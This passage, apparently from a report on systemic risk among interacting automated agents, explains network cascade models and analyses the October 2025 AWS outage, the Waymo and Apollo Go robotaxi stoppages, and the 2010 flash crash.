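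Well-connected nodes make a single network more resistant to random failures, but they offer much less protection when two networks depend on each other, because a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. For example, a large agent service might depend on a small company that checks passwords. How abruptly the networks collapse depends on the share of nodes that need a partner in the other network. Local fallbacks reduce this share, and if it is small enough, the collapse is gradual.

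### A cascade through four homes

In a simple example, four homes, A, B, C and D, share a solar battery. Each home has an agent that decides when to draw power and a hub that carries out the decision. The agent needs readings from its hub, and the hub needs instructions from its agent. To agree on whose turn it is, each agent also needs contact with at least one other working agent, and each hub with at least one other working hub. These requirements are a simplified version of the Buldyrev rule.

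The agents are linked in the line A–B–C–D. The hubs communicate by short-range radio, and the locations of the houses mean the hubs are linked in the line C–A–B–D. A bad update stops agent A.

| Round | What fails | Why | Total failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Agent A | Bad update | 1 |
| 1 | Hub A | Its agent has failed | 2 |
| 2 | Hub C | Its only link was to hub A | 3 |
| 3 | Agent C | Its hub has failed | 4 |
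| 4 | Agents B and D | Neither has a working agent to contact | 6 |
| 5 | Hubs B and D | Their agents have failed | 8 |

After three rounds with one new failure each, half the system has failed, and the other half fails in the next two rounds. If the agents had not needed the hubs, the cascade would have stopped after round 2 with three failures, because agents B, C and D could still reach one another, and so could hubs B and D.

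If the bad update had stopped agent D instead, hub D would have failed too, but the failures would have ended there because every remaining agent and hub would still have had a working neighbour. Agents A and D hold identical positions in the agents' network, one at each end of the line. A company that could see only its own agents therefore could not tell that losing A could bring down all eight nodes, while losing D could bring down only two.

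The effect of an extra link depends on whether it gives a device an alternative connection or makes it dependent on another device. If hubs C and D can also reach each other by radio, the original fault stops after agent A and hub A, because hub C can still communicate with hub D. But if hub B also needs a signal from hub A to work at all, hub B fails next and causes agent B to fail, so the total rises from two failures to four. Counting links without separating these two kinds would therefore be a poor guide to risk.

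### Do the models describe real networks?

The main objection to these models is that a map of the links leaves out too much. Electricity divides among all available paths according to the laws of physics, rather than taking the shortest route or moving to the nearest surviving node.

In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern North American grid, removing up to ten nodes at a time. They compared connectivity loss, which measures how many generators the remaining nodes can no longer reach, with the size of the blackout in a model that calculates power flows and disconnects overloaded lines.

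Connectivity loss and the blackout model showed some of the same broad trends, such as targeted attacks doing more damage than random failures. But the correlation between them across individual cases was only 0.477, and for random failures it was 0.210. Many disturbances that reduced connectivity by less than 10 per cent caused very large blackouts. The substations that seemed most in need of protection were those with the most links when judged by connectivity loss, but those carrying the most power when judged by the blackout model. A company that relied only on a map of the network could therefore spend money protecting the wrong substations.

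Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, challenged the Buldyrev result directly. They took a model of the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes, and gave it a communication network of similar shape. Then they varied the share of grid nodes linked to the communication network, removed 5 per cent of nodes at random, and checked how often the system kept at least half of its network connected or, in the power models, half of its customers' demand supplied. They ran four versions:

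- In the Buldyrev model, more links between the networks made the system weaker.
- In a "Vulnerable" power model, losing communication at once shut down the generators and customers' supply at that node. More links made this system weaker too.
- In an "Ideal" model, the communication network kept working throughout. More links made the system stronger.
- In an "Intermediate" model, a communication node became more likely to fail as its area lost more power, but its failure did not shut down the power there. More links still made the system stronger.

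The links helped because a control centre used them every simulated minute to collect readings and order the smallest cuts in supply and demand that would relieve overloaded lines. The Buldyrev model has no control centre, so its links can only spread damage. Korkali and colleagues also question the model's best-known example, the Italian blackout of 2003. They say that communication failures prolonged the blackout by hampering the recovery, rather than making it spread.

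These objections are convincing for power grids, though both papers compare simulations only with other simulations, not with recorded blackouts. They are less reassuring for homes. Grid communication systems usually have batteries, and engineers design them so that losing contact does not switch off a power station. A door lock or thermostat that stops working without its cloud service is closer to the "Vulnerable" case. Consumer agents also have no shared control centre that tries to protect the whole system, and each one works for its owner. Connecting more homes could still lower the risk if someone used the connections to reduce demand in an emergency and the devices kept working when the connections failed.

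For software, the missing detail is the companies' own rules rather than physics. When a service fails, its code and its rivals' code determine how often agents retry, where they turn next and how quickly a server refuses them. Companies already know the rules they write, so if they share them, a realistic model of agents may be easier to build than one of a power grid.

### What nobody has measured

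No one has published a value of R for consumer agents. Calculating it would require timestamped records from several companies, the same records needed to tell a cascade from a common-cause failure. A rough estimate might not need many incidents. In tests on simulated cascades, Dobson and colleagues found that 20 cascades were enough to estimate R with a standard deviation of about 0.13 or less. An estimate that precise could distinguish an R of 0.5 from 0.99 but not 0.9 from 0.99, although expected damage differs tenfold between those last two values. By the same calculation, reducing the error to 0.02 could take about 900 cascades.

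The thresholds are also unknown, as is the number of other agents a typical personal agent responds to. Researchers have begun to apply these models to groups of language-model agents. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) uses a branching number for claims that agents pass on, and *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) uses a few dozen tasks to test how extra links affect the spread of errors. Neither gives a figure for agents that shop or control heating. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) notes that little is known about how easily groups of AI models fall into cascades that don't correct themselves.

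The figure missing for the Motter–Lai model is how much spare capacity agent services and device makers' servers have on a busy winter evening. The Buldyrev model requires two missing figures, the share of devices that stop working without their agent or cloud service and the share of agents that can't work without those devices. Individual companies probably have some of these figures, and testers could learn more by disconnecting popular devices one at a time and recording which functions still work.

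All three models measure time in rounds, not minutes, so they leave out speed, which helps make a system tightly coupled. The cascade through the four homes took five rounds, but nobody has measured whether a round among real consumer agents would last a second or an hour.

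## Incident reports: household devices and robotaxis

The cascade through the four homes advanced in rounds of unknown length. In Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025, some rounds took seconds and others took hours. That outage and the mass stoppages of AI-driven robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan give some idea of how a fault among agents could spread, although none of them began with a consumer AI agent.

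### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents computers and software to other firms. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, programs that relied on its data centres in northern Virginia lost contact with DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use. The outage lasted until 2:20 p.m. the next day.

It began with a blank entry in the domain name system, which translates the name of an online service into the numeric addresses of its computers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the entry became blank. A program called the Planner regularly writes a plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently in separate locations to put the newest plan into effect, so that updates continue if one copy fails. That night, two copies interfered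 with each other:

1. One Enactor began to apply a plan. It checked once, at the start, that this plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner kept writing newer plans. A second Enactor picked up one of these and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. The second Enactor started its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
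4. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was by now out of date, so nothing prevented this.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use, and every address for DynamoDB disappeared with it.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying later plans, so engineers had to repair the entry by hand. This fits Perrow's warning that safety devices add parts that can interact. With a single Enactor, the clash could not have happened, but Amazon would have had no backup.

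Engineers identified the problem by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses at 2:25. Customers could connect to DynamoDB again by 2:40, just under three hours after the outage began, but about 80 per cent of the outage remained.

The next failure was in EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. A management program holds a "lease" on each of Amazon's physical servers and checks on the server every few minutes to keep the lease active. These checks need DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired while it was unreachable. Existing virtual machines kept running, but Amazon could not start new ones on a server without a lease. A similar fault at a company that gives each user's agent its own virtual machine could prevent new users from starting an agent without affecting existing users.

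When DynamoDB returned, the management program tried to renew the leases across all the servers. There were so many servers that attempts expired before the program could complete them, and it then queued new ones. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". For example, if the program could renew 1,000 leases a minute and each attempt expired after five minutes, it would finish 4,000 waiting servers in four minutes. But if 100,000 were waiting, 95,000 attempts would expire before their turn, and the program could spend all its time on expired attempts.

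AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other fixes, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were restored by 5:28 a.m.

Chan (2025), in *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services*, quotes an AWS statement from about 3:30 a.m. Pacific time that most operations were "succeeding normally now". This may have been true of most services, but the lease system was still in collapse, and the outage lasted almost eleven more hours.

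Renewing the leases let Amazon start virtual machines again, but a backlog of network settings had built up, and many new machines went into service before their settings arrived. Amazon's load balancers, which spread requests across many machines, use automatic health checks to remove any machine that seems faulty. These checks now alternately failed and passed on healthy machines. The repeated switching overloaded the checking system, which triggered an automatic transfer of traffic away from entire locations.

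Some applications were left with too few machines to carry their load, the kind of overload that Motter and Lai modelled. Amazon's monitoring detected the trouble at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36, engineers turned off the automatic transfers, which brought the healthy machines back into service. They turned the transfers back on at 2:09 p.m.

Inside Amazon, this was a cascading failure, with feedback loops in the lease queue and the health checks. Repairing the first fault could not end it because each later stage had a backlog that kept it going. Amazon plans to correct the timing defect, limit how much capacity a load balancer can withdraw when health checks fail, and limit new work according to the length of the queue. The two limits should reduce the branching number R, even for unforeseen faults.

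The outage also showed that a second data centre does not always protect against the loss of the first. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, could not run queries with one common type of login in any region of the world, because the software looked up user groups in Virginia wherever the customer was.

### Beds, doorbells and local fallback

For Amazon's customers, the outage was a common-cause failure. Snapchat, Signal and the McDonald's app were unrelated except that they used the same cloud company. Chan found that owners of Ring doorbell cameras and Alexa speakers, both Amazon products, were also reporting failures on the website Downdetector. According to BNN Bloomberg, over 4 million users and a thousand companies reported problems in total. The number of affected devices is unknown, since most owners probably never file a report.

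Eight Sleep sells a nearly $2,000 mattress cover that connects to the cloud and heats or cools each side of the bed. During the outage, the setting on one side of a couple's bed changed to 110°F (43°C) on its own, and they could not lower it. Another owner could not change the morning alarm because the app would not open, and other beds were stuck in awkward positions.

Eight Sleep's chief executive apologised on Monday, 20 October, and promised to work around the clock on a solution. On Tuesday, the company began shipping an "outage mode" that lets a phone control the bed over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, when the cloud is unavailable. A co-founder said owners can use it to turn the bed on or off, change its temperature and flatten its base, but did not mention the alarm.

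The speed of this fix suggests that a local fallback would not have been very hard to provide from the start. Eight Sleep also had a warning in June, when another outage left at least one customer unable to sleep. One angry customer argued that outages were bound to happen and that the company should never have sold a bed without a safe mode for them. That criticism seems fair, given how little the bed needed to do.

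A suitable fallback depends on the device. A thermostat can usually keep following its last schedule, but someone lying on a bed heated to 110°F needs an off switch. Bluetooth is enough for an owner in the bedroom, but an agent in a distant data centre could not use it to turn off a heater in an empty house.

The device also has to detect when to use its fallback. AWS had designed its customer support website to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the outage the system did respond, but with invalid data, and the website locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. Similarly, a thermostat that uses its fallback only when the cloud service stops responding could accept a setting of 40°C from that service. A limit on accepted temperatures, stored on the device, would protect against both a wrong setting from the cloud and an error by an AI agent.

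Local fallback would not have shortened Amazon's outage by a minute, but it would have kept the outage out of the bedroom.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A car in traffic needs a more capable fallback than a bed does. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's total there. Smart Cities Dive reports that the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later. Traffic signals went dark across much of the city, where Waymo was running a large fleet of robotaxis.

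Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. This worked for several hours, and Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m. Answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

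Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops, an average of about two per car, that lasted at least two minutes and in which the car could not proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted stops as cars when it reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA says people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases.

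At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants, spread across Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If each assistant took a minute per request, the team could answer 70 requests a minute. At 65 requests a minute, few cars would wait long. If requests rose 15 per cent, to 75 a minute, the queue would grow by five every minute. After an hour, 300 cars would be waiting, enough to disrupt traffic, and a new request would take more than four minutes to reach an assistant. The true rates are unknown, and Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many assistants it has for each car.

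Surfing Complexity's *Saturation* (2025), a blog post on the incident, notes that a company can rent more computers at short notice but not more trained people. It adds that Waymo had introduced the confirmation check to increase safety, so this was another safeguard that created a new way to fail. Waymo introduced the check early in the service, when it had fewer cars, and says it had worked well in smaller power cuts.

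Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to be at fault. He called the event an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. At the hearing, Waymo said it had delayed because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. These are understandable reasons for letting existing trips finish, but weaker reasons for continuing to accept new ones.

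In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed to pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If three are waiting in one lane, a remote worker does not help by clearing the rear car first, because it cannot move until the front car does. Smith speculated that Waymo's system treated each car as independent, and that a poor method of sorting requests could make delays grow faster than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo has since introduced a way to prioritize problems, which is consistent with his speculation but does not confirm it.

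The stoppage combined several of the patterns. The power cut was a common cause that darkened the signals. The surge of requests was a synchronised reaction, since hundreds of working cars responded to the dark signals in the same cautious way. The failure cascaded where stopped cars blocked others, and the resulting congestion probably caused further stops. Waymo says its total includes cars that were yielding behind another stationary vehicle or caught in ordinary traffic. It has not published how many stops were of each kind, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many resulted from the cascade.

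#### The effect on emergency services

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo blocked an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. Staff called Waymo's emergency hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The filing also reports that another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and that immobilised cars held up seven of the city's public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes.

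Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. They had little time to spare because emergency calls were about 40 per cent above the daily average. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo himself. The city had a smaller version of this problem on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response and the mayor had to send a text message. Koopman, quoted in Smart Cities Dive, called the December failure "entirely foreseeable", and the June incident shows that this was true at least of the hotline.

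The first car to obstruct firefighters was near the burning substation. They reached the scene within two minutes but then had to move a Waymo out of the way of other crews. Nothing suggests that the car seriously delayed them, but a serious delay would have prolonged the power cut and stopped more cars, creating a feedback loop between two separate industries.

#### Waymo's changes and the November 2026 storm

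Waymo's main remedy is a power-cut notice that it can now send to its entire fleet, after which cars at dark signals no longer need to contact remote staff (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has also set up alerts for sudden rises in such requests. The notice removes the cause of the queue, which is better than just hiring more staff. But it replaces many separate human checks with one instruction, so a notice sent to the wrong area could affect every car there.

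On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets around San Francisco. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, the company had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before suspending the service at about 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another became disabled elsewhere. That was far fewer than the dozens of cars that people had to retrieve the year before, and the early reduction probably helped. But a storm can be forecast, unlike a substation fire, and floods do not produce the same queue of questions about dark signals, so this storm tested Waymo's willingness to pause early more than it tested the new notices.

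Koopman worries more about an earthquake, and argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with one. Smith said that if the wireless networks had failed too, the cars could have received no remote help. A notice about a power cut might not reach them either.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

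Three months later, robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu's Apollo Go service in the Chinese city of Wuhan seem to have lost their connection in the same way. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. about cars blocking the roads. Reuters (2026) cites a traffic officer who said that at least 100 cars had stopped, and a police statement that blamed a "system failure".

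One evening, a passenger's robotaxi turned a corner and stopped, and its screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button and reached customer service, who said there was a network fault. The passenger then got out. Police reported no injuries, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) describes other cars stopped on major ring roads the same evening, several rear-end collisions, and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours.

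The ifeng article also gives the most specific account of the cause. It reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that made them stop where they were. The article names no source for this, but the account fits what passengers heard. In Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also considers a communication breakdown the most likely explanation. In late July, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) noted that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause. FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu still had not disclosed them.

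If the lost connection was the cause, the Wuhan incident was mainly a common-cause failure. It would also count as a synchronised reaction, because the cars could apparently still drive and all followed the same rule when the signal disappeared. A second communication link would make losing contact less likely, and a better rule would reduce the harm when it happens. A cascade inside Baidu's servers could have come first, as happened at Amazon, but only Baidu's records could show this.

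When a single self-driving car on a quiet street cannot continue, stopping is a sensible response. But analysts in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that the designers may not have considered what would happen if many cars stopped at the same time. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a self-driving car should reach when it cannot continue. Smith has argued for years that the term needs a minimum standard, because a car that pauses in a moving lane, where a human driver would not, only shifts the risk to other people.

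In June 2026, Chinese officials completed the final draft of a mandatory national standard along these lines. It would require a self-driving system to respond sensibly with its own onboard equipment when communication is unstable or remote help fails. This local fallback is much harder to provide than Bluetooth control for a bed, because the car has to find a safe place to stop, perhaps several hundred metres away, just when it has lost outside help.

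After the stoppage in Wuhan, Chinese authorities stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles and told local governments to carry out checks, as The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports. The freeze held back even companies whose cars had worked normally. Authorities resumed issuing licences in July, and by August some people could hail Apollo Go cars in Wuhan's outer districts. In November, however, local officials were still describing road tests in one district as preparation for a phased return, according to Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026).

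### A cluster of outages in November 2026

It is much harder to tell whether failures are connected when they hit different organisations within a few days than when hundreds of identical cars stop in one city. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. Many people suspected a connection, but the Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026), reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack.

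VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Trust, but prepare*, nevertheless called the disruption the first real wave of unintended consequences from powerful AI, though only some of the causes they list involve AI. The flights stopped after a switch from old copper wiring to fibre went wrong and a network problem overwhelmed older equipment, but banking executives and intelligence officials told lawmakers that hurried repairs to security flaws found by AI had contributed to some outages.

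The air-traffic failure could be a cascade within one organisation's network. The whole week would be a cascade only if one outage led to the next, such as a bank's systems failing because they depended on Microsoft's, and nobody has found such a link. Timing alone doesn't establish one. If serious outages happened independently at an average rate of one a week, a week with four or more would still occur about once a year, and people would remember it better than the quiet weeks.

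Hurried patches are a more plausible connection. AI can find flaws in many organisations' software at about the same time, and each organisation then rushes out a patch that may break something. This resembles a weak common cause because it raises the chance of failure in many places without making them all fail at once. Separating the organisations' networks would not reduce this risk. Testing patches on a few machines first would help, but each day of testing leaves the flaw open to attackers.

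### Which failures met the systemic test

None of these incidents met all three parts of the test for a systemic failure, but San Francisco's came close:

| Incident | Harm to outsiders | Essential service impaired | Beyond any one operator's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, October 2025 | Yes. People phoning firms that used Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. | Possibly, but the accounts of the outage mainly concern apps, websites and devices. | No. Amazon ended it by repairing its own systems. |
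| San Francisco, December 2025 | Yes. Cars blocked public transport and emergency crews. | Yes. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. | No. Waymo could have paused its fleet earlier. |
| Wuhan, March 2026 | Yes. Other drivers ran into stationary cars. | Not on the public record | Probably not. All the cars belonged to one service. |
| United States, November 2026 | Yes. The air-traffic fault stranded passengers. | Arguably, if air travel counts | No. Each operator could repair its own fault. |

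Waymo would have prevented much of the disruption in San Francisco if it had suspended its service earlier. By the time it did, many cars were already stuck, and the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Waymo could not have turned the traffic signals back on, but it controlled the cars that were making matters worse.

This may change, because San Francisco expects several more companies to put driverless cars on its streets. If five fleets were at the same junctions when the traffic lights lost power, no company could clear the junctions by pausing only its own cars. A similar power cut could then meet the third condition too.

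### What incident reports leave out

Much of the evidence on these incidents comes from the companies involved. Amazon's report is unusually detailed and includes embarrassing facts such as the missing recovery procedure, but Amazon chose what to include. Baidu has published no comparable account. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes how Waymo at first refused to disclose its stoppage figures, treating them as confidential. Waymo released the total three weeks later but still has not told the city where the cars stopped or for how long.

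Accounts of the same incident can disagree. Waymo told its regulator that its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals in the first hours, but the city's emergency director said problems with the cars began almost immediately. Waymo knew of two occasions when emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city had documented at least four. The city's records are also incomplete. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but says staff left many others unrecorded because they were busy with the emergency.

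Failures that people prevent are even less likely to appear in incident reports. The Machine Record has an entry for the November storm because two Waymo cars got stuck. If Waymo had taken its cars off the streets an hour earlier and none had got stuck, there might have been no incident to list, even though its response would have been the most useful example for other companies to copy.

This makes incident reports a poor basis for estimating R. Suppose a service has 100 faults, of which 80 go no further and 20 each cause one more failure. The average is 0.2 further failures per fault, which is fairly safe. If the company reports only the 20 that spread, an estimate based on those reports will be 1, the tipping point. Omissions can also make a fault seem to have caused fewer failures than it did. Amazon's report describes in detail how its own services failed one after another, but it does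 not mention beds or doorbells.

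## Market records: trading and pricing programs that react to one another

Markets provide the best-recorded evidence of what happens when independent programs interact. Trading programs react to one another all day, and many belong to rival firms that keep the programs' rules secret. An exchange automatically records every order, with the time it arrived and the account that sent it, while incident reports depend on what companies choose to disclose. Online shops publish much less, but the prices of two booksellers on Amazon once followed a pattern simple enough for a customer to work out.

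### Two sellers and a book about flies

In April 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost over $1.7 million each. Eisen kept checking the page until he worked out why, and explained it in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

About once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The product of the two multipliers is about 1.2684, so each full round raised both prices by almost 27 per cent. Starting from the prices Eisen first saw, the rules give:

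| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1.73 million | $2.20 million |
| 1 | $2.19 million | $2.79 million |
| 2 | $2.78 million | $3.54 million |
| 5 | $5.68 million | $7.22 million |
| 10 | $18.65 million | $23.70 million |

The last figure matches the peak that Eisen recorded on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook followed at $134.97. If both sellers had then kept their old rules, the price would have risen back above $23 million in 51 rounds.

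Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath probably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and charged more because it would have to buy profnath's to fill an order. The product of the multipliers determines whether this kind of feedback loop grows or fades, much as the branching number R does for a cascade. A price cap from either seller would have stopped the rise. If bordeebook had refused to go above $500, profnath would have settled at $499.15.

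The loop did little harm because nobody had to buy the book and each round took about a day. Share-trading programs can go through many rounds in a second.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, though no news could explain the fall. It regained nearly all of those points in the next fifteen minutes.

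Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report on the crash that year. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*. The report traces the trouble to the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. Investors use it to bet on the whole market, or to protect themselves against a fall, without trading 500 separate shares. One contract was worth about $55,000, and all E-mini trading took place on a single exchange, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). In New York time, the crash went as follows:

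1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 contracts worth $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. Its selling program aimed for 9 per cent of the trading volume in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.
2. Fast traders bought many of the contracts. Their strategies involved holding contracts only briefly, so they sold them on, often to one another. In one period of 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
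3. Other traders bought the falling contracts and at the same time sold shares, or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This is cross-market arbitrage, which profits from price differences between markets. It carried the selling from Chicago to the stock exchanges.
4. Buyers withdrew. Many firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved unusually far, so that staff could check what was wrong. By 2:45:28, the remaining orders to buy E-minis covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.
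5. Sales of only 1,100 contracts then pushed the price down by 12.75 points, more than 1 per cent, in about half a second, according to testimony by CME Group, which runs the exchange. The gap between the best price to buy and the best price to sell, normally 0.25 points, widened to 6.5.
6. An automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when it resumed, and the E-mini then rose by more than 40 points.

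The selling program's rule made a feedback loop possible. If volume doubled from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the program would aim to sell 9,000 contracts in the next minute instead of 4,500, even if the extra volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts around, with no new buyers. By 2:45, it had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

The withdrawal in step 4 was a synchronised reaction. A firm that stops trading when prices look wrong protects itself from a faulty data feed or a bug in its own program. When many firms stop at once, sellers cannot find buyers, which makes prices look even more wrong. Perrow's warning about safeguards applies well to this stage of the crash, because each stop was prudent for the firm that installed it.

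#### The second fall, in individual shares

While the E-mini was recovering, the prices of many individual shares and funds were still collapsing. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 at 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. These trades happened because the serious offers had gone, leaving only placeholder quotes, which some dealers had entered at absurd levels because they had to quote a price but did not expect anyone to accept it.

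Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. Many had come from small investors who had left stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. A stop-loss order resembles a charging rule or heating schedule that a household approves once and then forgets. In an ordinary fall, the order works as its owner intended, but in a crash it adds to the selling and may sell at almost any price.

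The five-second pause applied only to trading on the CME, so it could not stop the fall in individual shares, which traded on other exchanges. Kirilenko and colleagues call the crash a "systemic intraday event", which fits well because no single operator could have stopped it everywhere. The crash does not meet the stricter test for consumer agents, because it interrupted orderly share trading for about twenty minutes and did not cut off an essential service such as electricity or payments.

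### What the fast traders did

Many people blamed the crash on high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. Kirilenko and colleagues could check this because the CFTC gave them the E-mini's transaction records for 3 to 6 May, which identify the buyer and seller in every trade. From over 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold throughout the day but kept their holdings small. They used only the three days before the crash for this, so that behaviour during the crash could not affect the classification. They classed the 16 busiest of these accounts as High Frequency Traders and the rest as Market Makers.

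The 16 accounts took part in 34 per cent of the trading volume before the crash and 29 per cent on the day. Yet their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and those of the Market Makers never exceeded 1,500. The mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000. The 16 accounts could hold only a small fraction of that sale despite handling about a third of the volume, so volume was a poor measure of spare capacity in Motter and Lai's sense.

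The researchers then compared changes in the fast traders' holdings with changes in price, second by second. This relationship was statistically the same during the crash as on the previous three days, but it changed for the slower Market Makers. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts as prices fell further. The researchers do not claim that these sales caused the fall, because prices and holdings affect each other.

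This finding makes it unlikely that the fast traders started the crash by suddenly changing their strategy. Their strategy could still have been harmful, because the same rule that does no damage on a calm day may do damage when few buyers are left. Testing each program in normal conditions would probably have revealed nothing wrong. The records include completed trades but not cancelled orders, so they cannot fully show how willing traders were to buy.

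### Rival explanations

#### A broken link between markets

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, two finance researchers, put more weight on arbitrage. Arbitrageurs normally connect a seller in one market with buyers in others by buying from the seller and quickly reselling elsewhere. Menkveld (2017) explains in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* that when this link fails, a large seller finds only local buyers. The two researchers found that gaps between prices for the same asset on different exchanges became unusually wide before the crash, both for the E-mini and SPY and for the 31 most heavily affected shares.

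The mutual fund company lost money because arbitrage failed to keep E-mini and SPY prices in line. At the worst moment, someone could have bought an E-mini for over 1 per cent less than the price at which others were offering to buy SPY. Yueshen estimates in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that such differences cost the company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. It had sold most of its contracts after the pause, when E-mini prices were recovering more slowly than SPY prices.

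The regulators concluded that arbitrage spread the selling to shares, whereas Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* attributes part of the fall to the absence of arbitrage. Both could be right if arbitrage worked for the first few minutes and then stopped. Connections have similarly mixed effects in the models of linked power grids, where they can bring in spare capacity or pass on an overload. The timing supports Menkveld and Yueshen, because the price gaps widened first. But late data or general alarm could have caused both the gaps and the crash, and the paper's abstract calls the evidence only "suggestive".

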